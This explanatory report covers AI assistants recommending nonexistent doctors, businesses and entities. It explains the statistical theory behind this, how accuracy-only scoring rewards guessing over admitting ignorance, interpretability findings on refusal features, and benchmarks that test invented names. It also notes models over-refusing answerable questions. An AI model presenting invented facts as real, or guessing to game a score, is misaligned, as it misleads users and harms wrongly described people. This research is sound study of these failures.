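# Fabricated businesses, products, people and legal cases in AI recommendations

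## What a fabricated recommendation is and how an assistant produces one

A fabricated recommendation is an answer in which an AI system presents a nonexistent business, product, person or court case as real. The system is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a search engine that writes its own answers. Both use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask these assistants which doctor to see, where to eat and which firm should manage their savings, and some of the providers and businesses they recommend do not exist. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, found that when a model recommended doctors and nursing homes in American cities without searching the web, most of the names it gave matched no entry for that city in the official register.

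The everyday word for this is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. The US standards agency NIST prefers "confabulation" in its 2024 catalogue of generative AI risks, and notes the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to software. All these words also cover errors such as wrong dates and misquoted speeches. This report is about fabricated entities, which are named things, such as clinics, restaurants, products, people or court cases, that a model presents as real but that do not exist.

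Suppose someone asks an assistant to name three family doctors in Port Ellery, a mid-sized American city. (Port Ellery and everyone in it are fictional.) The assistant can produce the names in two ways.

### Names from memory

The model can answer by generating text alone. It converts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A request like this one makes a numbered list likely, and the numeral 1 makes "Dr." likely. The model then adds a first name that is common among American doctors, a surname that goes with it, "MD", and a practice name that combines the city with "Family Medicine". It may also add a street address. Each piece is a sensible continuation of the text before it, but the model doesn't look the doctor up at any step.

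Model memory is what a model can produce in this way from training alone. The term is a little misleading, because the model contains billions of numerical parameters rather than a file with one row per doctor. Training adjusted these parameters until the model predicted its training text well, and the same parameters encode English grammar, the multiplication table and whatever that text contained about Port Ellery. If hundreds of pages mentioned Dr. Miriam Oduya of the harbour clinic, her name may be by far the most likely continuation, and the user gets a real doctor. But most family doctors belong to the long tail, the very many entities that public text mentions only a few times each. Training leaves little or no trace of them, so the probability spreads over thousands of plausible names, and the model may write one of those.

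The assistant may also abstain by declining to name anyone or answering "I don't know". An abstention is a continuation of the prompt like any other, and training can make it more or less likely. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A request for three names is harder to score because one reply can contain a real doctor, a retired one and an invented one.

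A model's memory also stops at its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, so a doctor who retired a month later still appears in that text as practicing. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but the downloaded model answers only from memory unless the user connects a search tool to it.

### Names from a search

An assistant can instead search for information before it answers. Google describes this process for developers who connect its Gemini models to its search engine. The model first assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a reply. The reply comes with the queries, the web sources, and a record of which sources support which parts of the text.

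The assistant's search queries may differ from the user's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a person in the San Francisco area who asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT may estimate the person's location from their internet address and send a search company the query "top restaurants San Francisco". If it has a saved note that the person is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants instead. Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. For Port Ellery, it might search separately for the best family doctors, practices that accept new patients, and reviews.

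Grounding means giving a model outside material on which to base its answer. It is called retrieval-augmented generation when a search supplies the material. Google grounds its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results, in this way. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (Google, 2025) describes a customised Gemini model running alongside the ranking systems that order the ordinary results. The material can also come from a prepared list. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) uses two forms of restaurant request. In the open form, the model received a neighbourhood's name, its coordinates and a search radius, and had to return ten restaurants. In the constrained form, it also received a list of 100 real restaurants with their addresses and had to choose ten from it. Every restaurant on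 the list was already known to be real, which a web search does not guarantee.

A search adds retrieved pages to the text the model works from, but the model still writes its reply token by token. Names on those pages become much more probable, so the reply will usually draw on them, though a detail the pages lack can come from memory. The pages can also be wrong, and OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

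A user often cannot tell whether an answer came from a search. ChatGPT "may" search when a question would benefit from current information, and a reply that used a search "may" include citations. Working links are decent evidence of a search, but a reply without them may still have used one. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that an answer written without a search often gives no sign that the names in it are unverified.

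### Five errors that look alike

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines them as output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context the model was given. This covers a name written from memory that matches nothing real, and a reply that departs from the pages a search returned. The definition fits less well when the reply follows a page exactly and the page is false. For someone who needs a doctor, it is more useful to classify mistakes by what it would take to catch them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about scientific references, saying that where people need to focus their checking depends on whether a model invents a paper, declines to answer, or names a real paper with the wrong details. Recommendations involve at least five cases that should be distinguished.

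The recommended entity may not exist. For example, an assistant might recommend Dr. Karen Whitlow of Port Ellery Family Medicine, 410 Main Street, when there is no such doctor or practice. Nursing homes are easy to fabricate because so many real ones have formulaic names. An assistant can produce "Port Ellery Nursing & Rehabilitation Center" by adding a city to a template. To detect the fabrication, the user would have to search for the name in an official register, such as the licensing board's, and check what is at the address. Finding no match is not conclusive, since doctors change surnames and businesses change names.

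A recommended entity may exist, but in another city. Dr. Samuel Ortega is a licensed family doctor, but his practice is 900 miles away. A user who types only his name into a national register will find him and be reassured. The check has to match both name and place, and preferably specialty, because a model that combines a common first name with a common surname will often produce a real doctor's name by chance. To account for this, Ibrahim and Zaki count a name as a match only if the register lists it in the right city and state. They then test whether the matched doctors practise primary care more often than chance would predict.

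A recommended entity may have closed. The Harbor Street Clinic, for example, treated patients for thirty years and shut last spring, but its genuine reviews, photographs and directory entries are still online. An assistant can make this error from memory, if the closure came after its training cutoff, or from search, if the pages it finds are out of date. Only recent evidence will reveal the error, such as the current status of a licence, a closure notice or an unanswered phone call.

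An assistant may also attach facts about one real entity to another, often one with a similar name or trade. This is called conflation. For example, Dr. Priya Nair does practise in Port Ellery, but the assistant wrongly adds that the licensing board suspended her in 2023. The board suspended a Dr. Priya Nayar in a neighbouring county. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on hallucination and its regulation, defines conflation more broadly, as merging distinct pieces of information into a distorted picture. Checking Dr. Nair's name, city and specialty won't reveal the error, because all three are correct. The user has to check each important fact against a source that identifies the doctor by something more specific than a name, such as a licence number. Few people would think to do so, and the error mainly harms Dr. Nair.

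An assistant may also repeat a planted entity, which is a false business or product that people, rather than the model, have invented and put on the web or in search results. For example, a marketer who sells patient enquiries builds a website for "Port Ellery Premier Physicians", writes its reviews and adds it to a few directories. The assistant searches, finds the pages and repeats the name. This is the only case in which another web search makes matters worse, because the same pages come up again and seem to confirm the answer. The user needs a source that the marketer cannot write to, which in practice means an official register or a visit. Google states that it designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and that they therefore generally do not hallucinate as other systems might. That gives some protection against the imaginary Dr. Whitlow, but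 less against a fake business with a good website. Google acknowledges the problem of "data voids", which are searches for which the web holds little good information and poorer material can surface.

These distinctions also matter when interpreting the match rate, a common measure of the share of recommended names that researchers find in a reference list for the place they asked about. An unmatched name may be invented, but it may also belong to a doctor in another city, a closed restaurant, or a practice just outside the city limits. Ibrahim and Zaki say that their match rates understate how many recommendations are real because suburban and renamed providers count as unmatched. Chen and colleagues count a restaurant as a hallucination when their database has no sufficiently similar name near the neighbourhood, so the result depends partly on how complete the database is. A matched name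 can also be a bad recommendation, as with Dr. Nair, who would count as a match despite the suspension.

Researchers can avoid some of this by asking about things they know do not exist. A model's false acceptance rate is the share of such questions it answers as though the thing existed.

### Three names in place of ten links

Search engines have always returned some bad results, but a conventional results page lists web pages, so a false clinic can appear there only if somebody has made a page for it. An assistant that writes from memory can recommend a clinic that nobody has ever built or advertised.

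Search results also give the reader more to judge by than an assistant's answer does. Ten links come with web addresses, snippets of text and often dates. A reader can see that one result is a hospital's own site and another is an advertisement, notice that a clinic appears in only one obscure directory, and scroll down for more results. An assistant's answer often consists of three names with no supporting information. Ibrahim and Zaki call this the "referral layer", since the user's decision starts from the names and not from pages to evaluate. Chen and colleagues write that earlier systems ranked places, whereas language models help to construct the set of places from which people choose. A doctor left off a list of three can't appear further down, as they could in search results, and an invented doctor on the list takes the place of a real one.

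The list also does not show which of its entries is weakest. Even if Dr. Oduya's name came from hundreds of pages and Dr. Whitlow's from none, the assistant gives both a title, a practice and a street number, in the same tone. NIST attributes much of the risk of confabulation to this confident presentation, which often leads users to believe false content.

### Strong at proofs, unreliable on nursing homes

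Weak technology no longer explains these fabrications. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several checking programs. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence had begun. Yet language models can still invent a nursing home, and the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall,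 is 68%, achieved by another Claude model.

Some of the contrast comes from the kind of knowledge involved. OpenAI observes that large models rarely misspell words or leave a parenthesis open, because spelling and punctuation follow consistent patterns, while no pattern will reveal a pet's birthday. The form of a nursing home's name follows a pattern, which a model learns extremely well, but whether a home of that name exists in Port Ellery is an arbitrary fact, like the birthday. The model can therefore use a real skill to produce a convincing name for a home that doesn't exist. Mathematics also offers a test that recommendations lack. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, but nothing comparable checks whether Dr. Whitlow exists before the recommendation reaches the user.

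That still does not explain why a model with no information about nursing homes in Port Ellery makes one up when it could write "I don't know."

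## Why models invent names: the statistical argument and evidence from inside the models

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, ideally, declines when it has nothing reliable to offer. According to the best-known explanation of fabrication, pretraining produces a model that writes plausible falsehoods, and post-training fails to stop this because developers judge their models with tests that reward guessing. The claim about pretraining is a theorem that holds wherever its assumptions do, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives and has less evidence behind it.

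### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a base model should be expected to be wrong even if its training text contained no errors. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A clinic's existence and its telephone number are both close to arbitrary.

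The proof starts from a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone collects mentions of Port Ellery businesses, and a fifth of those mentions are of businesses that appear only once in the collection. The estimate is that about a fifth of further mentions will be of businesses not in the collection. The collector nearly missed the businesses that appear only once, so their share of the mentions indicates how much is still missing.

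The proof also uses calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text at about that rate. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because correcting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves its predictions of text.

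If a fifth of real mentions are of businesses absent from the training text, about a fifth of a calibrated model's mentions must be too. Nothing in the model's training distinguishes the real businesses missing from the text from imaginary ones, and there are vastly more imaginary ones, so nearly all of that fifth is false.

Kalai and Vempala state the result as a lower bound. For at least 99% of training sets, the hallucination rate is no smaller than the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus three corrections: the model's miscalibration; 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, which is tiny for most kinds of arbitrary fact; and 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents. They also showed that the bound could not be much higher. A program that usually repeats a memorised fact, and otherwise picks at random from the statements it has never seen,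 would be useless for writing, but it can be well calibrated and wrong no more often than the share of facts that appear once.

The proof relies on strict conditions. It assumes that the world does not change, that documents are independent and contain at most one fact each, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also relies on a "regularity" condition, which in its simplest form requires every statement absent from the training text to be equally likely to be true. Business names do not fit this condition well, since a town is more likely to have a "Port Ellery Family Medicine" than a "Port Ellery Submarine Dentistry". The proof still works if the likelihoods are somewhat uneven, but it gives a weaker bound. It also needs the unseen facts to be about equally common in future text. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without this second assumption the correction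 grows with the size of the training set until the bound is too weak to be informative.

In the basic statistical model, a statement counts as a fact if and only if the source of the training text has some chance of producing it. A real clinic that nobody would ever write about would therefore count as a hallucination if a language model named it.

### A town of 1,000 businesses

The 2023 theorem describes a model that produces text unprompted. OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends it to questions, and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. Each question has one correct answer, which is random and tells the model nothing about the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

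error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose the training text gives the telephone numbers of 1,000 businesses in Port Ellery, and 200 of these numbers appear only once. A rough but memorable simplification of the paper's formula is that a base model should get at least 20% of the numbers wrong, because 20% of them appear only once. The paper uses the same simplification for birthdays.

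N is the number of examples, not businesses. If each of the other 800 numbers appears five times, there are 4,200 examples and the singleton rate is only 4.8%. The rate is low because the theorem assumes that people ask about businesses in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so well-known businesses dominate the average. For the rate to be 20%, the 1,000 would have to be the total number of examples, including 200 one-offs.

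Even then, the sample is too small. With N at 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound falls far below zero and guarantees nothing. The 20% figure for Port Ellery is therefore only an illustration of the principle. The theorem gives a useful bound only for large collections. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them one-offs, and 10,000 plausible wrong numbers for each business, the corrections shrink to about 0.015 and 0.0002, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.5% of the time.

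### Telling true statements from false ones

The result for one-offs is a special case of a more general one in OpenAI's paper, which compares writing with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or not. Half the test statements come from real text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test without further training, because the examiner can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is now the total number of possible falsehoods. The paper proves that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on the test.

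The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. When the model accepts a falsehood, that falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's writing errors as to its test errors. When the model rejects true statements, they fall below the 1/E threshold. In a calibrated model, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability as they do in real text. The true ones can account for only a little of that total, since each gets at most 1/E, and falsehoods make up the rest.

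The result explains why models spell reliably but invent nursing homes, since only the spellings are easy to classify. It also covers cases where a pattern exists but the model represents it badly. For instance, models have miscounted the letters in a word because they receive text as tokens rather than letters.

For some of the entities that people ask about, a model's poor representation of the facts may matter more than how many of those facts appear only once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala noted that their theorem does not explain why models invent academic references, because a published paper usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, several indexes and other papers' bibliographies. Models were already notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggested that they might lack the capacity to store so many titles. In *Evaluating large language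 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the OpenAI paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text.

Family doctors could be in a similar position. A licensing board, a hospital and several directories may all list the same doctor, so the doctor, unlike a lunch, may be mentioned more than once. But developers try to remove duplicate text before training, and directory pages are often near copies of one another. The theorem doesn't establish how often a typical doctor appears in the final training text, which would have to be measured.

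### More mentions, better recall

The singleton bound separates facts that appear once from facts that appear more often, but actual recall improves more gradually. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took factual questions and counted the documents in several pretraining datasets that mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions competitively. Models given retrieved documents depended less on what they had seen in training.

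That work is four years old, and the models it tested are obsolete. Later research has confirmed the pattern, though mostly on smaller or older models. *CoLoTa* (2025) reviews several studies in which models recalled obscure facts less well. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It answered 62% correctly when the fact was well known and 33% when the fact was obscure but probably in its training text. One of the obscure questions was who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The model confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

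Large models recall far more than this. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 71% of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, many of which are obscure, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. But better recall does not by itself stop fabrication, because a model still has to respond in some way to the questions it can't answer.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

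Post-training could teach a model to abstain on those questions, but OpenAI argues that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

Suppose a model has a candidate answer with a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, so the model should guess, even if the chance is only 1%. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing at 30% scores an average of −1.8 (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3), so the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

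The paper examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications. The *Nature* version illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA. o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made many fewer errors.

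Kalai and colleagues also tested a crude remedy for wrong answers on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the model sometimes discarded an answer that was right. The other three models showed the same trade-off, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy for all four.

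The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust its guessing to the stakes. When they did this, the models abstained more as the promised reward for abstaining rose, and the remedy improved every model's score. The models still guessed too much. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

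The experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalise an honest improvement. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise such scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much the scores have influenced what developers build.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

The statistical argument relies only on the probabilities a model assigns to text, not on how the model computes them. Other researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether a model answers or refuses.

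Each layer of a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers, often called features, correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. They can then strengthen or suppress one feature while the model runs and see how the output changes. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation because it tests whether the feature affects the output.

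Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They found some features that respond to names of athletes or films the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it can't. When they strengthened the "known" features for an unfamiliar name, the chat version of the model stopped refusing and invented an answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" features for a familiar name, it refused questions it could normally answer. The "unknown" features also weakened the parts of the network that retrieve an entity's attributes, so they affect recall as well as refusal. The forum post *Localising recognition* follows up by searching for a small set of individual neurons that separate known from unknown entities.

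Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and traced it in more detail. They asked which sport was played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the question as plain text to continue, the model wrote "pickleball". Given the same question as an assistant, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers. The researchers confirmed this by manipulating the features. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical"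 instead of "Basketball".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the facts it needs. The Anthropic team asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model had plenty of information about Karpathy, although it could not recall his papers. That was enough to prevent a refusal, and the model then gave the most plausible title for someone in his field. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

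The same thing could happen with recommendations. A request for family doctors in a large city mentions a familiar place and profession, but the model may have no reliable information about any doctor there. If the familiar parts of the request suppress the refusal, the model will write names anyway. The experiments did not test this, because they used questions about people the user had already named. They do show that recognizing a subject and knowing the requested fact are separate inside a model, and that a refusal can depend on whether the model recognizes the subject rather than whether it knows the fact.

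The Anthropic researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, although it should have under the simplest account. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than naturally occurring signals.

In Kazei's tests of small models, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the 784 questions. All 147 concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly all named a year. It refused none of the obscure older questions, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to have learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, rather than when it lacks the answer. Kazei then pushed the model's activations towards refusal just before it began to reply. On the questions it had been getting wrong, its replies now opened like refusals, typically with a phrase beginning "As", but only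 about a third of them went on to refuse. The rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening, without changing its activations, worked equally well.

The model's probabilities were little help in spotting the inventions. On average, Qwen3-1.7B gave each token of a correct answer a probability of about 0.90, and each token of an incorrect answer or a refusal about 0.86, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped heavily. The inventions with the highest probabilities averaged 0.95 per token. A simple filter that blocked low-probability answers would therefore let many inventions through and stop many correct answers.

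### Objections, and the distance to real products

The singleton bound applies to calibrated base models, but the assistants that recommend doctors have been trained further and are generally not well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala, who discovered the bound, warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and note that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this because such a system is badly calibrated as a model of text. It rules out a system that both imitates its training text faithfully and never errs.

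Models can therefore abstain instead of inventing an answer, and some do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of invented bacteria and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". Individual models accepted between 0.5% and 92% of the names as real species. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest rate, which fits OpenAI's claim that avoiding hallucination does not require a larger model.

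This spread also casts doubt on scoring as the main cause. Developers compete on similar leaderboards, so a shared incentive cannot by itself explain why one model invents almost nothing and another almost always does. Differences in training probably matter a lot. Kazei notes that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. Of the small models he compared, the Llama model's activations most clearly indicated whether an answer would be correct, but this is only one model and it differs from the others in many ways. A defender of the scoring argument could reply that incentives explain why the problem has lasted so long across the industry, and that individual developers resist them to different degrees. Both can be true, but saying that developers resist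 incentives to different degrees is a weaker claim than saying that scoring explains why fabrication persists.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. OpenAI acknowledges that when a search finds nothing useful, a model tuned for accuracy still does better by guessing.

None of this gives a fabrication rate for ChatGPT or any other product. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know how often each business appears in the training text, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish. The researcher would also need the finished assistant's miscalibration, which the formula subtracts. Post-training can make miscalibration large enough to cancel the bound, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure of it can be impractical to compute. The theorems also weight all false statements equally, so a wrong telephone number for a real clinic counts the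 same as a clinic that does not exist.

The theory is harder to apply to lists because it mostly concerns questions with one answer. OpenAI suggests counting a longer reply as an error if it contains any falsehood. Suppose an assistant can name three doctors in Port Ellery, each with an independent 90% chance of being real. The chance that all three are real is about 73%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. It would therefore give all three names if each were scored separately, but only two if the reply were scored as a whole, since the chance that two names are both real is 81%.

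## Controlled tests with names known to be false

Researchers can measure abstention directly by asking a model about something they know does not exist. They make up a name, check that nothing real has it, ask an ordinary question about it and count how often the model answers as if it were real. For example, a researcher might invent a bookshop in Port Ellery called Lantern & Quay and ask an assistant for its opening hours. Any hours the assistant gives are wrong, whereas a recommended business that researchers cannot find might still exist.

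By contrast, when a researcher asks for three family doctors, the model supplies the names and the researcher must find out which are real. This tests something different from asking about a name known to be false, since a model could reject Lantern & Quay and still invent a bookshop when asked to list some. Software packages are a useful case because researchers have tested models on them in both ways.

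### How PhantomBench makes its names

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 names of things that do not exist. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are entities, mostly events such as festivals, conferences, elections and accidents, plus a few hundred creative works and places. The test has no category for businesses, and the researchers left out people for privacy reasons.

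A program made the entities by splitting up the names of real events and recombining the pieces. For example, it joined "Methods in", a common opening for conference names, to "Intelligent Human" to make Methods in Intelligent Human. It also produced the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and the Dock Hill miners' strike. The program made the terms by replacing half the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". A model produces a plausible nursing home name in much the same way, by adding a city to a template.

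The researchers then searched Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code, for each name and discarded any they found. Dolma is incomplete and stops in 2023, so a few of the remaining names may belong to something real. Two people also rated a sample on a five-point scale and found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, with an average specificity of 2.6 against 3.6. A model may more readily treat a vague name as a description, so the results may not apply exactly to a name as specific as a clinic's.

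### "Is it real?" and "Where was it?"

Some of the questions in PhantomBench ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does and ask what it is, or when or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or not. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

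Six small open-weight models took the full test. On average, they accepted 16.2% of the names when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Among them, Google's Gemma 3 12B had the highest average on any one kind of question, accepting 86.7% of the names when asked about meaning. Averaged over all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B accepted 73% of the names, Mistral 7B 34%, Gemma 2 9B 17%, Qwen 3 8B 10%, Qwen 2.5 7B 9% and Llama 3.1 8B 7%. In one exchange, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and said it was also known as the North Tarrytown train disaster.

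The other 15 models took smaller versions of the test. The table gives the percentage of replies in which selected models accepted the name, on a set of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Is it real? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
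| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 48 | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |

The effect of wording is clearest in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, which accepted 5% of the names when asked whether they were real and 80% when asked where the event took place. The model may often be able to detect false names but check for them only when asked, or a direct question about existence may invite the answer "no". The effect of wording varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of the entities even when asked directly whether they were real, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted false names least often when asked for a date.

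Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen 3 models improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did much worse. Llama 3 70B accepted more invented names than the 8-billion model on almost every question. Specialist training did not reliably help either, which matters if people choose a medical or legal model hoping for a safer answer. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version, but the legal model SaulLM accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from.

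A reply that rejects the name can still contain made-up information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included false information about something related.

### Invented bookshops in real cities

The questions in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) were closer to those that customers ask. They used 1,950 invented names: 900 businesses, 900 events and 150 products. Each business was of an ordinary type, such as a restaurant, café or bar, and was set in a real city. One question asks for information about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong.

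Language models made up these names. Models often recognise their own inventions as false, and even Mistral Nemo, which accepted most names from any source, accepted its own least often. The researchers therefore rotated the job among GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo, with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. They then kept only the names that a search engine did not find.

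They also made 8,000 names by shuffling the parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, an imaginary animal. A separate part of the benchmark uses short questions with answers in Wikipedia to measure how often each model declines a question it could reasonably be expected to answer. The table gives percentages for nine of the 13 models, all from 2024.

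| Model | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Accepted shuffled species and medicines | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 11 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 20 | 83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 69 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11 | 48 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13 | 60 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 67 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 66 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21 | 61 | 19 |
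| Mistral Nemo | 76 | 91 | 1 |

Some of the models' apparent skill at spotting false names is a general readiness to say "I don't know", as the last column shows. Llama 3.1 405B accepted almost none of the invented businesses, but it also declined more than half of the questions that had answers. GPT-4o accepted nearly a fifth of the invented businesses and hardly ever declined a real question. Jung and Gonen found the same pattern in PhantomBench, where the models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often when asked about well-known things.

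Qwen2.5 14B only appears to escape the trade-off. It accepted few inventions and declined few real questions, but 78% of its answers to the real questions were wrong. It could flag the bookshop Storyhouse as unfamiliar and still make up facts about real subjects.

All 13 models accepted more of the shuffled names than of the invented businesses and events. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the false bacteria names. Every word in a shuffled species name comes from a real one, and those familiar words may trigger the signals that make a model treat an entity as known, though Bang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to test this.

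### Why mid-sized cities may be the hardest

In its simplest form, the long-tail account predicts that models should do worst in the most obscure places. Bang and colleagues checked this by sorting their cities and countries into three groups, according to how often the names occur in Google's collection of digitised books. The models accepted invented businesses and events most often in the middle group. (One sentence in the paper's main text has this the wrong way round, but its appendix and the researchers' own explanation agree.)

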